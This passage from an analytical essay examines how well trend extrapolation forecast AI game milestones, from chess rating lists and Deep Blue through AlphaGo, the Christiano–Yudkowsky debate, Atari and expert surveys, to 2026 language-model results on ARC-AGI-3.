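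The association stopped publishing at the end of 2023. A forecast about its 2026 list would have needed a fallback, such as the CCRL list of chess programs, which was still being updated in 2026 (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). The two lists use different scales, so the forecast would also have needed a way to convert between them.

### One trend, two dates

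At the end of 1997, the year Deep Blue won, the best program on the Swedish list was HIARCS 6.0, with a rating of 2418 on an ordinary 200 MHz Pentium computer. If champion level means 2800, it was 382 points short. At 54 points a year, closing that gap would take about seven years. The top rating on the list reached 2800 at the end of 2004 and passed Kasparov's peak of 2851 in 2006.

Deep Blue used chips built for chess and examined 200 million positions a second. Its hardware put it about seven years ahead of the list without a faster rate of progress. A forecaster who allowed any computer should have expected an earlier date than one who allowed only a desktop machine, even if both assumed the same yearly gain.

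Matches against people show a similar pattern. Programs on commercially available computers drew a match with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and two with Kasparov in 2003. In December 2006, Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, then world champion, 4–2. Deep Fritz ran on a computer that was more powerful than the one the Swedish association was using, but was not purpose-built.

The list also allows a simple back-test. Each row uses the average gain since 1984 to forecast when an ordinary computer would reach 2800:

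| Forecast made at the end of | Top rating | Average gain per year | 2800 reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1923 | 97 | End of 1996 |
| 1990 | 2138 | 85 | Autumn 1998 |
| 1993 | 2235 | 67 | Spring 2002 |
| 1997 | 2418 | 61 | Spring 2004 |

The 1997 forecast was off by less than a year, but the 1987 forecast was eight years too early because its slope was based on three years of fast gains. These figures come from the published table of yearly leaders. A forecaster at the time may have seen somewhat different ratings, because the ratings were later adjusted.

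The 1987 forecast would still have looked like a success. It missed Deep Blue's victory by about five months, but it was about desktop machines, which were then nowhere near champion level. The forecast assumed too steep a slope and ignored special hardware, and these two errors cancelled out. If the forecaster had specified the hardware in advance, the forecast would have counted as a miss.

### Why chess suited extrapolation

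The rules of chess stayed the same, so a win in 1984 meant the same as a win in 2004. Programs could easily play each other thousands of times, and the champion's published rating served as a threshold.

Thompson's rule also helps explain why the trend was roughly straight. If each doubling of speed adds a similar number of points, and speed doubles at regular intervals, the rating rises by a similar amount each year. At Hyatt's figure of 50 to 70 points per doubling, with speed doubling every 18 months, faster computers alone would add 33 to 47 points a year. Better programs added more, so a forecaster had two known reasons to expect the gains to continue.

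The threshold was still slightly uncertain, since using Kasparov's peak of 2851 instead of a round 2800 delays the date on the Swedish list by two years. The wording of the milestone affected the date more. A program running on a Pentium computer had already knocked Kasparov out of a rapid tournament in 1994, and an earlier version of Deep Blue won a single game from him at normal speed in February 1996.

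### Luck in the two Deep Blue matches

Kasparov recovered from that loss and won the 1996 match 4–2. IBM then heavily upgraded the machine, and it won the 1997 rematch 3½–2½. By the Elo formula, the 1996 score corresponds to a machine 120 points weaker than Kasparov, and the 1997 score to one 58 points stronger. But six games measure a player's strength only to within about 110 points either way, which is two years of progress on the Swedish list.

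A simple calculation shows how often machines of different strengths would have won such a match. It assumes that the games are independent and that 40% are drawn, close to the actual five draws in 12:

| Deep Blue's strength compared with Kasparov's | Chance of winning a six-game match |
|---|---|
| 120 points weaker | 8% |
| 60 points weaker | 21% |
| Equal | 40% |
| 60 points stronger | 62% |

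A somewhat weaker machine could have won in 1997 and a somewhat stronger one could easily have failed to, so the result is modest evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. A forecaster could have used the trend to predict roughly when a close match would become possible, but not who would win it.

Match conditions, which a rating doesn't capture, also affected the odds. Kasparov could not study Deep Blue's recent games, while IBM's team could study his and was allowed to modify the program between games. Kramnik had much better conditions in 2002. He practised for months with a copy of the program he would face, and its developers had to stop changing it before the match.

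The 1997 match was level after five games, and Kasparov blundered early in the sixth. If he had drawn that game, the match would have ended 3–3 and the milestone would have remained open. IBM, which refused a rematch and dismantled Deep Blue after winning, might have tried again. If it had not, the first match win over a reigning champion might have been Deep Fritz's in December 2006, nine and a half years later. Kurzweil's forecast would then have failed, even though the ratings on the Swedish list would have been the same.

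## Go: the same progress read as on time and as ten years early

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google-owned DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. People at DeepMind said experts had thought such a win was a decade away. But one programmer had come close to the right date by extending the trend in playing strength.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Chess programs search ahead and then score the positions they reach, but this worked badly in Go. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto explain in *Go-bot, go* (2014) that a Go player can have more than 250 possible moves per turn, against about 40 in chess, and that nobody had found a simple rule for scoring a Go position. Around 2006, programmers switched to Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position,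 the program plays many games from it to the end, choosing random moves for both sides, and counts the wins. It simulates more games for the moves that have done well so far.

### Stones, ranks and the KGS server

Go players of unequal strength can have an even game if the weaker one starts with extra stones on the board. Amateur ranks measure this handicap. They begin at about 30 kyu for a beginner, count down to 1 kyu, then count up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Each rank is worth roughly one stone, so a 5 dan gives a 2 dan three stones.

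Professionals have their own scale, from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller steps. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts each professional grade as a third of a stone, so professional ranks of 1 to 9 dan correspond to amateur ranks of 6⅓ to 9 dan.

KGS is an internet server where people and programs play Go. It ranks both by their results, and those ranks are the best record of program strength in the years before AlphaGo. Nobody kept a rating list for Go programs as detailed as the Swedish one for chess programs.

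Grace (2013) collected the existing records in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* and concluded that programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. One source was the Ing Cup, a tournament whose winning program played strong teenage trainees for prizes, with a handicap that shrank as programs improved. Progress there averaged slightly under a stone a year but was very uneven. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't change in three others.

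The KGS record was smoother. According to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, the program Zen rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. None of these records held hardware fixed. Grace found that doubling a program's computing power added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels, and estimated that hardware might account for about half of all progress.

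### Seven forecasts

In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated that superhuman play would arrive in 2015, which Brundage counts as one year off. The same year, in *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a Go forum member called recent progress stunning, since Zen had reached 1 dan only about two years earlier, and guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also extrapolated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that programs had been improving by about one dan a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

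The best-known ten-year forecast was an answer to an interview question, not an extrapolation. In 2014, a reporter from Wired asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom answered, adding that he did not like to make predictions. The article, *The Mystery of Go*, also cites a similar 2007 forecast by Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue. Hsu expected the kind of search that had worked in chess to produce a champion-level machine within ten years, and he doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant role.

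Schaeffer and colleagues, who had developed a strong Go program, wrote in July 2014 that programs would "eventually" match the best professionals. In early 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long that would take. Bowling said five years at most.

| Forecast | Basis | Date | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu, 2007 | Judgment | By 2017 | Correct, but a different method won |
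| Yamashita, 2011 | Extrapolation | 2015 | One year too early |
| Forum member, 2011 | Loose extrapolation from two years of ranks | About 2021 | Five years too late |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Extrapolation at one dan a year | About 2024 | Eight years too late |
| Coulom, 2014 | Judgment | About 2024 | Eight years too late |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, 2014 | Judgment | "Eventually" | Impossible to score |
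| Bowling, 2015 | Judgment | By 2020 | Correct |

The three extrapolations are nine years apart, so extrapolating was not enough to produce a good date. Hsu and Bowling have an advantage in the table because they gave the latest dates they expected, which are easier to get right than central estimates. Brundage points out that nobody had surveyed experts rigorously, so the claim that "the experts" expected another decade is based on a few selected people. He and others had also called Coulom too pessimistic before AlphaGo's results came out.

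### How one stone a year becomes four years or ten

Forecasters could agree on the rate of progress and still disagree about the distance left. Take January 2012 as the starting point. By then, according to a post in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), a version of Zen had reached 5 dan in games at a slow pace. The target is a 9-dan professional:

| How the forecaster counts | Steps left | Steps per year | Even match |
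|---|---|---|---|
| Every grade, amateur or professional, is one step | 10 | 1 | 2022 |
| A professional grade is a third of a stone | 4 | 1 | 2016 |
| A professional grade is a third of a stone, and Zen's rate since 2009 continues | 4 | 1⅓ | 2015 |

In the first row, the program has to climb to 6 dan and then through nine professional grades, at a year each. But if those nine grades span less than three stones, the whole climb takes four years. Bostrom and the forum member may have got ten years some other way, but the difference shows that "one dan a year" is ambiguous unless the forecaster says which kind of dan.

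There was also a reason to expect slower progress near the top. *The Mystery of Go* describes a study in which the cognitive scientist Michael Harré tested how well nearby stones predict a player's next move. Moves became more predictable as players got stronger, then less predictable near professional level. If professionals were playing in a fundamentally different way, a trend among amateur ranks might not have continued into the professional ranks.

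Even the starting point depended on whether the forecaster used fast or slow games. Zen reached 5 dan in fast games in June 2011, six months before it did so in slow ones.

### The slowdown before AlphaGo

Yamashita's date was good partly because two departures from the trend offset each other. After 2012, programs improved more slowly than the extrapolated trend, and then AlphaGo closed the gap.

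Matches against professionals show the slowdown. In 2012, Zen beat the 9-dan professional Takemiya Masaki with a handicap of four stones. *Densei matches*, a record of yearly matches between the best programs and a 9-dan professional, lists the same handicap for 2013 and 2014. In 2013, Crazy Stone won its game by 2½ points and Zen lost. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2014 that progress had been slower over the previous few years.

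computer-go.info counts a four-stone handicap as 3½ stones, which puts the programs of 2014 at about 5½ dan. A forecaster who still trusted one stone a year would have expected an even match in autumn 2017. KGS ranks after 2012 gave a much later date. A program had reached 6 dan by March 2012, but it was January 2016 before an experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range. At one rank in almost four years, the last two would have taken until late 2023. A careful forecaster who kept updating on the newest data would thus have replaced a good date with a worse one.

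The experimental Zen reportedly used neural networks, which programmers had begun to try in Go in late 2014. Brundage notes that a Facebook program using them gained two or three dan within a few months. In May 2014, a reader commenting on a blog post about the Wired article had asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning for Go. The reader was curious what strategies would emerge but did not expect the approach to match the best programs. Another reader thought ten more years would be enough, but found the date hard to predict because so little money went into computer Go.

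### AlphaGo and its hardware

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two kinds of neural network, a policy network that suggests promising moves and a value network that estimates who is winning. DeepMind trained them first on human games from KGS and then on games AlphaGo played against itself.

In October 2015, AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion, though Fan won two of five faster informal games. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) reports that a single-machine version lost one of 500 games against other programs. This version also beat them when they started with four free moves. A record of 499 wins and one loss corresponds to an Elo lead of about 1,080 points.

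On the day before the match against Lee, Brundage published an analysis of how much of this lead came from computing power. DeepMind had tested many versions of AlphaGo on different hardware:

| Version | CPUs | GPUs | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 48 | 1 | About 2200 Elo, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen |
| Version in DeepMind's main comparison | 48 | 8 | Far above earlier programs |
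| Largest | 1,920 | 280 | Well over 3000 Elo |

Crazy Stone used slightly fewer CPUs (ordinary processors) than the smallest AlphaGo and no GPUs (graphics chips that do many calculations at once). AlphaGo's lead on comparable hardware was therefore uncertain, and Brundage thought the newest version of Zen might have matched the smallest AlphaGo. The 500-game result doesn't contradict this, since the single machine in that test probably had eight GPUs.

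The largest version used 40 times as many CPUs and 280 times as many GPUs as the smallest, which is between five and eight doublings. If processors double in power every two years, a machine of the smaller size would take 11 to 16 years to match DeepMind's cluster. The extra hardware added more than 800 Elo points.

Hardware alone raised the same program from amateur to professional strength, and Brundage concluded that the human range may be a small part of the possible range of skill. If DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, with faster chips and the same algorithms, the first version might have jumped straight from amateur to superhuman level. The size of a jump therefore depends partly on when someone decides to fund the work.

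DeepMind also put far more work into the project than earlier developers had. Its team had 15 to 20 people, whereas individuals, pairs and university groups had written most Go programs. Brundage wanted separate records for different levels of resources, so he would not compare AlphaGo directly with Crazy Stone. He thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the published trend. It was unclear whether it was ahead of a trend adjusted for effort, data and hardware, because almost nobody was modelling such trends.

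### The match against Lee Sedol

Brundage also projected AlphaGo's strength in the match by plotting its Elo rating against the number of GPUs and extending the line. DeepMind's tests had allowed two seconds per move, and AlphaGo would have closer to five minutes against Lee, which is 150 times as long, or just over seven doublings. Even with no improvement to the program, the extended line reached about 3500, roughly Lee's rating.

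The projection assumed that extra computing power would help as much at higher levels as at lower ones. Grace's data on earlier programs suggested that it helped less at higher levels, but the projection left some room for this. Going from just over 3000 to 3500 in seven doublings requires about 70 points per doubling, less than the 100 that earlier programs had gained. Because DeepMind was also improving the program itself, Brundage gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning.

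Other forecasters were less confident. Just before the match, users of the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 65% and 64% chance of winning, respectively. Yudkowsky later recalled that "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record, had given it only 20%. When somebody pointed out the higher figures, he replied that both sites were open to everyone and that he had meant only the superforecasters.

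AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1. During the first game, Yudkowsky (2016) had written in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that a 3–2 result would surprise him most, because DeepMind had chosen the date in advance and AlphaGo was unlikely to be almost exactly as strong as Lee on that day. Lee seemed far outclassed after the third game but won the fourth. Yudkowsky then added a note that this partly invalidated the essay, and that people may be able to exploit a program's flaws for longer than he had thought.

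The 4–1 score is weak evidence of how strong AlphaGo was. If the two sides had been equal, AlphaGo would have won 4–1 about 16% of the time. With a 400-point Elo lead, the chance would have been 31%, only about twice as high.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky do the arithmetic

In September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about whether AlphaGo had broken the trend. Christiano expects AI to improve gradually enough that trends give warning, while Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps and regards AlphaGo as one. In a 2016 essay, Yudkowsky had compared AlphaGo to a curve that breaks upwards, because its matches against Fan and Lee were only five months apart.

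Christiano first measured progress in stones. Programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and in 2012 they played at 4 to 5 amateur dan. According to DeepMind's own figures, the version that beat Fan about four years later was 4 to 5 stones stronger. Christiano attributed one of those stones to greater computing power during play, which leaves three or four stones in four years, close to the old rate. He thought this version was within one or two stones of the best human players, and that more computing power could therefore close the gap.

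But DeepMind kept improving the program after it beat Lee, so Christiano also looked at a later version. He called it AlphaZero, which also plays chess, but the paper he cited is about AlphaGo Zero, the October 2017 Go program that learned without human games. This program was about 8 stones stronger than the earlier AlphaGo. Christiano put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend, subtracted about 3 for computing power, and suggested it was six years ahead of schedule. He then lowered this to about five years because the rating method probably exaggerated the gap.

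After Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones, Christiano repeated the calculation in Elo points. DeepMind's figures equated one stone with 230 points, and he estimated the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year. AlphaGo Zero was some 3,200 points above the programs of 2012:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

Only about five years had passed, so the program was 11 years ahead. Christiano subtracted at least two years for hardware and something for the fact that games between versions of one program exaggerate differences in strength. That left seven to nine years. In a later edit he put his overall best guess at ten:

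| Stage of the argument | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|
| Progress measured in stones, after allowing for hardware | About 6 |
| Also allowing for exaggerated ratings | About 5 |
| Progress measured in Elo, with no allowances | 11 |
| Elo, after allowing for hardware and exaggerated ratings | 7 to 9 |
| Final best guess | About 10 |

Christiano conceded that ten is much more than five and that he had understated how much of the gap had closed by the time AlphaGo reached Lee's level.

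The lead depends on the assumed rate of progress. If a stone is worth 230 points and programs gained exactly one stone a year, 3,200 points are 14 years of progress, so the lead is nine years instead of 11. Exaggerated ratings could change the lead more. If a quarter of the 3,200 points came from games between related programs, the remaining 2,400 would be 12 years of progress at 200 points a year, and the lead would be seven years.

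Games against people offer a rough check. In *go lives*, Lantz interviews someone who says another program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its games against professionals while giving them two stones. A 90% score corresponds to 382 Elo points, and a two-stone handicap, counted as 1½ stones at 230 points each, adds 345. FineArt would then be about 730 points stronger than its opponents. By Christiano's figures, AlphaGo Zero is roughly 2,100 points stronger than a 9-dan professional.

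The two numbers describe different programs, and FineArt played casual games at a minute per move. A stone is also probably worth more Elo points among professionals than among amateurs, which would raise FineArt's figure. Still, if AlphaGo Zero's real advantage over people was closer to 1,100 points than 2,100, it was about six years ahead of the trend. Ten years is a reasonable estimate from the published ratings, but those ratings may not apply to games against people.

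### Did anyone pick the metric in hindsight?

Yudkowsky objected that Elo is the obvious metric for a competitive game. He worried that somebody could "fiddle their hindsight" until they found a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. He asked what the chess record would look like measured in pawn handicaps. He also thought that going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years was an enormous leap, and suspected that the early 5-dan ranks came from narrow conditions, such as fast games.

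Christiano replied that the graph he had posted was from 2014, before AlphaGo. Grace's report, which he cited for the rate of one stone a year, is dated December 2013. Go players had also measured strength in stones long before there were Go programs, so nobody invented this metric to explain AlphaGo.

But the reply doesn't cover the whole calculation. DeepMind published the conversion of 230 Elo points per stone in 2016, and in 2021 Christiano chose 2012 as his starting point. He also explained that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, equal to one stone among amateurs, so a program eight such stones stronger than Lee would not necessarily beat him if it gave him an eight-stone handicap. Yudkowsky had reason to ask, since the unadjusted Elo lead was almost twice Christiano's first estimate.

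His suspicion about fast games was also partly justified. Zen first earned a 5-dan rank in games played at 15 seconds per move, but its slower version had caught up by January 2012.

The choice of period matters more than the choice between stones and Elo. A commenter quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that progress comes in successive S-shaped curves and stops if the next curve doesn't appear. On this view, a line drawn through the Monte Carlo programs to AlphaGo hides the fact that the Monte Carlo programs had stagnated. Between March 2012 and January 2016, the top KGS rank rose by only one, or about 60 Elo points a year at 230 points per stone. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero's 3,200 points would take more than 50 years.

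Three decades are a better baseline than four years because progress had stalled and jumped before. But the long average predicts the next few years only if something ends the stall. By 2014 there were already things that might end it, including neural networks and the money a large company could spend. Alex Champandard, who works on AI for games, remembered experts agreeing at a meeting in about 2015 that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go.

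*CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) charts the best ratings on a server where Go programs play each other. The ratings rose slowly up to 2012 and were much higher in 2016, after the arrival of deep learning. The server was offline in between, so the chart cannot show whether the rise took four years or a few months.

Progress inside DeepMind may have been fairly smooth. One reader of the debate granted this but called it an example of the same problem, because after the event somebody can always find a metric, a group and a period for which the trend is a straight line. Outsiders could not have used DeepMind's internal ratings to forecast anything.

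### When the champion lost, and how strong programs became

Christiano's own figures give different answers for the version that beat Fan and for AlphaGo Zero. The table takes 4½ stones as the first version's gain since 2012 and subtracts the allowances he made for hardware, one stone for the first version and two years for the second:

| | AlphaGo, October 2015 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
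| Elo points above the programs of 2012 | About 1,035 | About 3,200 |
| Years of progress at 200 points a year | 5 | 16 |
| Years that had passed, by Christiano's count | 4 | 5 |
| Years ahead of the trend | 1 | 11 |
| After allowing for hardware | 0 | 9 |

A forecast about the champion's defeat needed only the first column. The old trend pointed to about 2016, and Lee lost in March of that year. If the milestone is a win over the top-ranked player, the trend was slightly early, since AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May 2017. Either way, someone with public data and the right conversion for professional ranks could have made a good forecast.

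The same forecaster would have been badly wrong about 2017. The trend implied that, a year after drawing level with the champion, programs would be about one stone stronger and people would still win a fair share of games. Nothing in the trend suggested AlphaGo Zero. A Go player could rely on it to decide whether to bet on Lee, but not to predict how long professionals would stay competitive.

In January 2017, bayu's *Human level far below the optimum* compared chess and Go. Chess programs took about ten years to go from beating top players to never losing to them, and Go programs took about one. Chess programs gained about 54 points a year on the Swedish list, or about 540 in ten years. At Go programs' earlier rate of 200 points a year, the same gain would take 2.7 years. The earlier trend in Go therefore already implied a much shorter period than in chess, and DeepMind's faster progress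 shortened it further.

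## Other games: Atari, StarCraft, Angry Birds and language models at play

Chess and Go forecasts each concern a single game. The standard Atari test combines 49 to 57 games from an old home console, so a forecaster also has to decide how to turn dozens of results into one number. Researchers train a fresh copy of the same learning program on each game, normally with the same settings throughout, and compare it with a professional game tester who worked for DeepMind:

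relative score = (program − random play) / (tester − random play)

Random play therefore scores 0% and the tester 100%. In March 2016, Brundage put the median across games well above 100% and the mean around 600%, although programs had still not reached the tester's level in a few games. The mean was so high because programs beat the tester by enormous margins in some games. Five invented games show how the two averages behave:

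| | Scores in the five games | Mean | Median | Games at human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20%, 80%, 130%, 250%, 2,520% | 600% | 130% | 3 of 5 |
| The program doubles its best score | 20%, 80%, 130%, 250%, 5,040% | 1,104% | 130% | 3 of 5 |
| It reaches human level in its worst game instead | 100%, 80%, 130%, 250%, 2,520% | 616% | 130% | 4 of 5 |

A forecast that AI will beat people at every Atari game depends on the lowest score, which neither average tracks.

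### Brundage's Atari forecasts

In April 2016, Brundage extrapolated the mean and the median, each as a straight line and as an exponential. In May he forecast a median of 190% to 250% by the end of the year. In January 2017 he judged the forecast about right, because the results in two new DeepMind papers fell near the bottom and the top of that range. But his *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) puts the 2016 record at about 150% with the same settings for every game, and about 250% with settings tuned to each one. The first figure is below his forecast range, and the second is just inside it.

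For 2017 he added confidence levels. The last column of the table allows only programs that used about as much computing power as earlier ones:

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Any computing power | Similar computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median between 300% and 500% | 80% | True (434%) | False (223%) |
| Median between 400% and 500% | 60% | True (434%) | False (223%) |
| Mean between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | True | False |
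| Over 120% in the game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | False |

The 434% came from Ape-X, a system in which many copies of the program play at once and send their most useful experiences to a central learner. The 223% came from Rainbow, which combined several recent methods. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped with the grading, warned that comparing Ape-X with earlier systems partly measures how much computing power researchers have.

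Brundage counted the first three forecasts as true because he had set no limit on computing power. He reported a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than a coin toss (0.25). That included a sub-forecast he had meant to leave out, and without it the score for the 11 forecasts he graded is 0.21. The three forecasts based on fitted trends averaged 0.12, and the other eight averaged 0.25. If he had held computing power fixed, the three would have averaged 0.45 and his overall score would have been 0.30, worse than a coin toss. The three are also weaker evidence than they seem, because he graded two of them on the same 434% figure.

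Brundage concluded that extrapolation had worked better than gut feeling, the popularity of a research topic or the opinions of a few optimistic experts. He had relied on such experts for Montezuma's Revenge, where a program has to explore for a long time before it scores at all. One run of a 2016 program had already passed 120%, but its other runs did not, and Brundage had not said whether the best run or the average would count. All his errors overestimated progress, partly, he noted, because forecasts such as "over 120%" had no upper limit and so could not turn out too low.

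### What the experts expected in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance*, surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016. They asked when 32 milestones would become feasible, and put each question to a random few dozen respondents:

| Milestone | Answers | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players on new levels | 39 | 2019 | No known win |
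| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 37 | Early 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time | 24 | 2022 | AlphaStar came close in 2019 |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 38 | 2025 | Agent57 did so on the 57 standard games by April 2020 |

The Atari milestone may have arrived about five years early. In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) thought it more likely than not that DeepMind's Agent57 had shown the task to be feasible. The program had played only 57 of several hundred Atari games, but the researchers who built the test had picked 50 of them at random from a list of suitable games. The human comparison was weaker, because the tester had practised each game for about two hours and Grace easily found higher scores online. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander words the milestone as beating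 "the best human Atari players" and marks it as not yet reached, although the original question asked only about professional testers.

The median was already well above 100% in early 2016, four years before Agent57. Anyone who used the median as the metric for "all Atari games" would have declared the milestone reached far too soon.

StarCraft 2 is a strategy game in which players command armies in real time and can't see most of what the opponent is doing. In the later survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the question also requires the program to play from a video of the screen. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that DeepMind's AlphaStar beat top players and ranked in the top 0.15% on the European server, or roughly the top 1,000 players, but did not beat the very best.

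Brundage had used a lower threshold, giving a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. AlphaStar beat two professionals that December, but DeepMind didn't announce the wins until January 2019. A judge who resolved the forecast on New Year's Day would have wrongly marked it as failed, so forecasters should specify whether the event or its announcement has to come before the deadline.

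The survey can show whether the experts' dates tended to be too early or too late, but not whether extrapolation works, since respondents didn't have to give a metric or a trend for the milestones. The group's date also depends on how one combines the answers. For StarCraft, Grace and colleagues got 2022 by averaging the respondents' probability curves, while Alexander got 2020 by using the median answer.

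Across all 32 milestones, Alexander found six that came earlier than the experts had expected and six that came later or were overdue. A repeat of the survey in 2022 casts doubt on what looks like excellent calibration. The typical predicted date was now three years later than in 2016. Angry Birds went from 2020 to 2024 and StarCraft from 2020 to 2025. The 2022 respondents expected the poker milestone in 2027, eight years after Pluribus had reached it. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years based on how hard a task sounds, regardless of the current year. If so, some of the accurate predictions from 2016 were luck.

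### Why Angry Birds is still open

In Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a catapult at towers of blocks and has to foresee how the towers will fall. An annual competition for programs began in 2012, with the goal, according to Renz's *AIBIRDS*, of playing at least as well as the best people. People were still undefeated in 2017, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*. In July 2019, Renz, Ge and colleagues asked in *AI meets Angry Birds* whether AI could overtake people that year. The survey had also pointed to 2019.

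AI apparently didn't reach the Angry Birds milestone on time. Alexander later listed it as the only one of the 32 milestones to fall outside the experts' 90% range, and nobody appears to have published a win over the best players since.

But the experts may not have been wrong. The survey called a task feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. A program's failure in a small academic competition doesn't settle that question, and no leading lab is known to have put a year of work into the game. A forecast of an actual win has to include the chance that somebody tries. Suppose there is a 90% chance of success if a leading lab makes the effort, a 5% chance if none does, and a 20% chance that one will bother:

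0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

The same forecaster can then consistently give 90% to "feasible" and 22% to "done".

Attempting a game also takes less effort now. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top* (October 2026), researchers had AI agents develop programs for 12 competitive games and entered them in existing human rankings. Agents' programs took first place in six of the games, and results were generally weaker in games with more complex rules. If someone gave such agents a neglected game like Angry Birds, a milestone that had been open for years could be reached without any change in the underlying trend.

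### Arimaa: 400 points in a year

A prize can keep people working on an obscure game. Omar Syed designed Arimaa, a game played with an ordinary chess set, to be easy for people to learn and hard for computers. He offered $10,000 for a program that could beat top players on standard hardware by 2020. David Wu's program Sharp won the challenge in 2015.

Sharp had gained about 400 Elo points over the previous year. Two changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many smaller ones made up the rest. So there was no single breakthrough, but anyone who looked only at results against people could still have been surprised. By the Elo formula, a program that gains 400 points to draw level with a champion would have had an expected score of 9% against that champion the year before. The best chess programs on the Swedish list took more than seven years to gain 400 points.

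If the 400 points come from games between versions of Sharp, they may overstate its progress against people, as with AlphaGo. Syed's challenge also specified the threshold, the hardware and a deadline, which few AI forecasts do. But it was not a forecast, because he gave no probability that a program would win by 2020.

### Language models at chess and Pokémon

Specialised chess programs surpassed people long ago, but general language models are still weak players. Around the start of 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rating of 1033 in one ranking, well below that of an average club player. In July, the best models on another test still lost up to 8.5% of their games by making illegal moves.

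Yet prediction market traders, also around the start of the year, gave a 44% chance that a language model would beat a "super-grandmaster" (usually a player rated at least 2700) at chess by the end of 2028. If the two scales are comparable, a model would have to gain almost 1,700 points in three years, or about 560 a year, ten times the average rate on the Swedish list. The 44% figure makes more sense as a bet that some company will train a model specially for chess, or that a model will win a lucky game, than as a forecast made by extending a trend.

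Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue in May 2025, which AInauten News' *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games* (2026) calls a rare exception to language models' poor record in video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed. These two completions aren't enough to calculate a rate of progress. A forecaster would also need the number of moves each model made, and would have to hold fixed the software that helped it read the screen and remember where it had been.

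### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100% in a year

The ARC Prize Foundation released a better test in late March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score for each level is

(human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 100%

A model that takes ten times as many moves as the human therefore scores 1%, and later levels count for more. Sources define the human baseline differently. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described it at launch as the second-best of ten first-time players. The test's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses the upper-median player among those who finished the level, such as the third of five. If the first baseline player took 10 moves and the second took 12, a model that took 20 would score 25% against the first and 36% against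 the second.

Scores rose very quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Keeping its reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The last column comes from a test OpenAI ran itself after complaining that the official software discarded its model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI used two settings that preserve the reasoning and summarise older material instead of cutting it off. It says the settings tripled the score, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so the two percentages may not cover the same games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer and nobody developed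 them for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

There was at least one dated forecast. In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that if one extended the line on the chart "the way the AI guys like to do", the test would be saturated by the end of the year. He named no set-up, threshold or curve. The table below supplies a threshold of 90% and draws three lines through the March score and the 7.8%, taken as three and a half months apart:

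| What rises in a straight line | 90% reached |
|---|---|
| The score itself | Autumn 2029 |
| The log-odds of the score | December 2026 |
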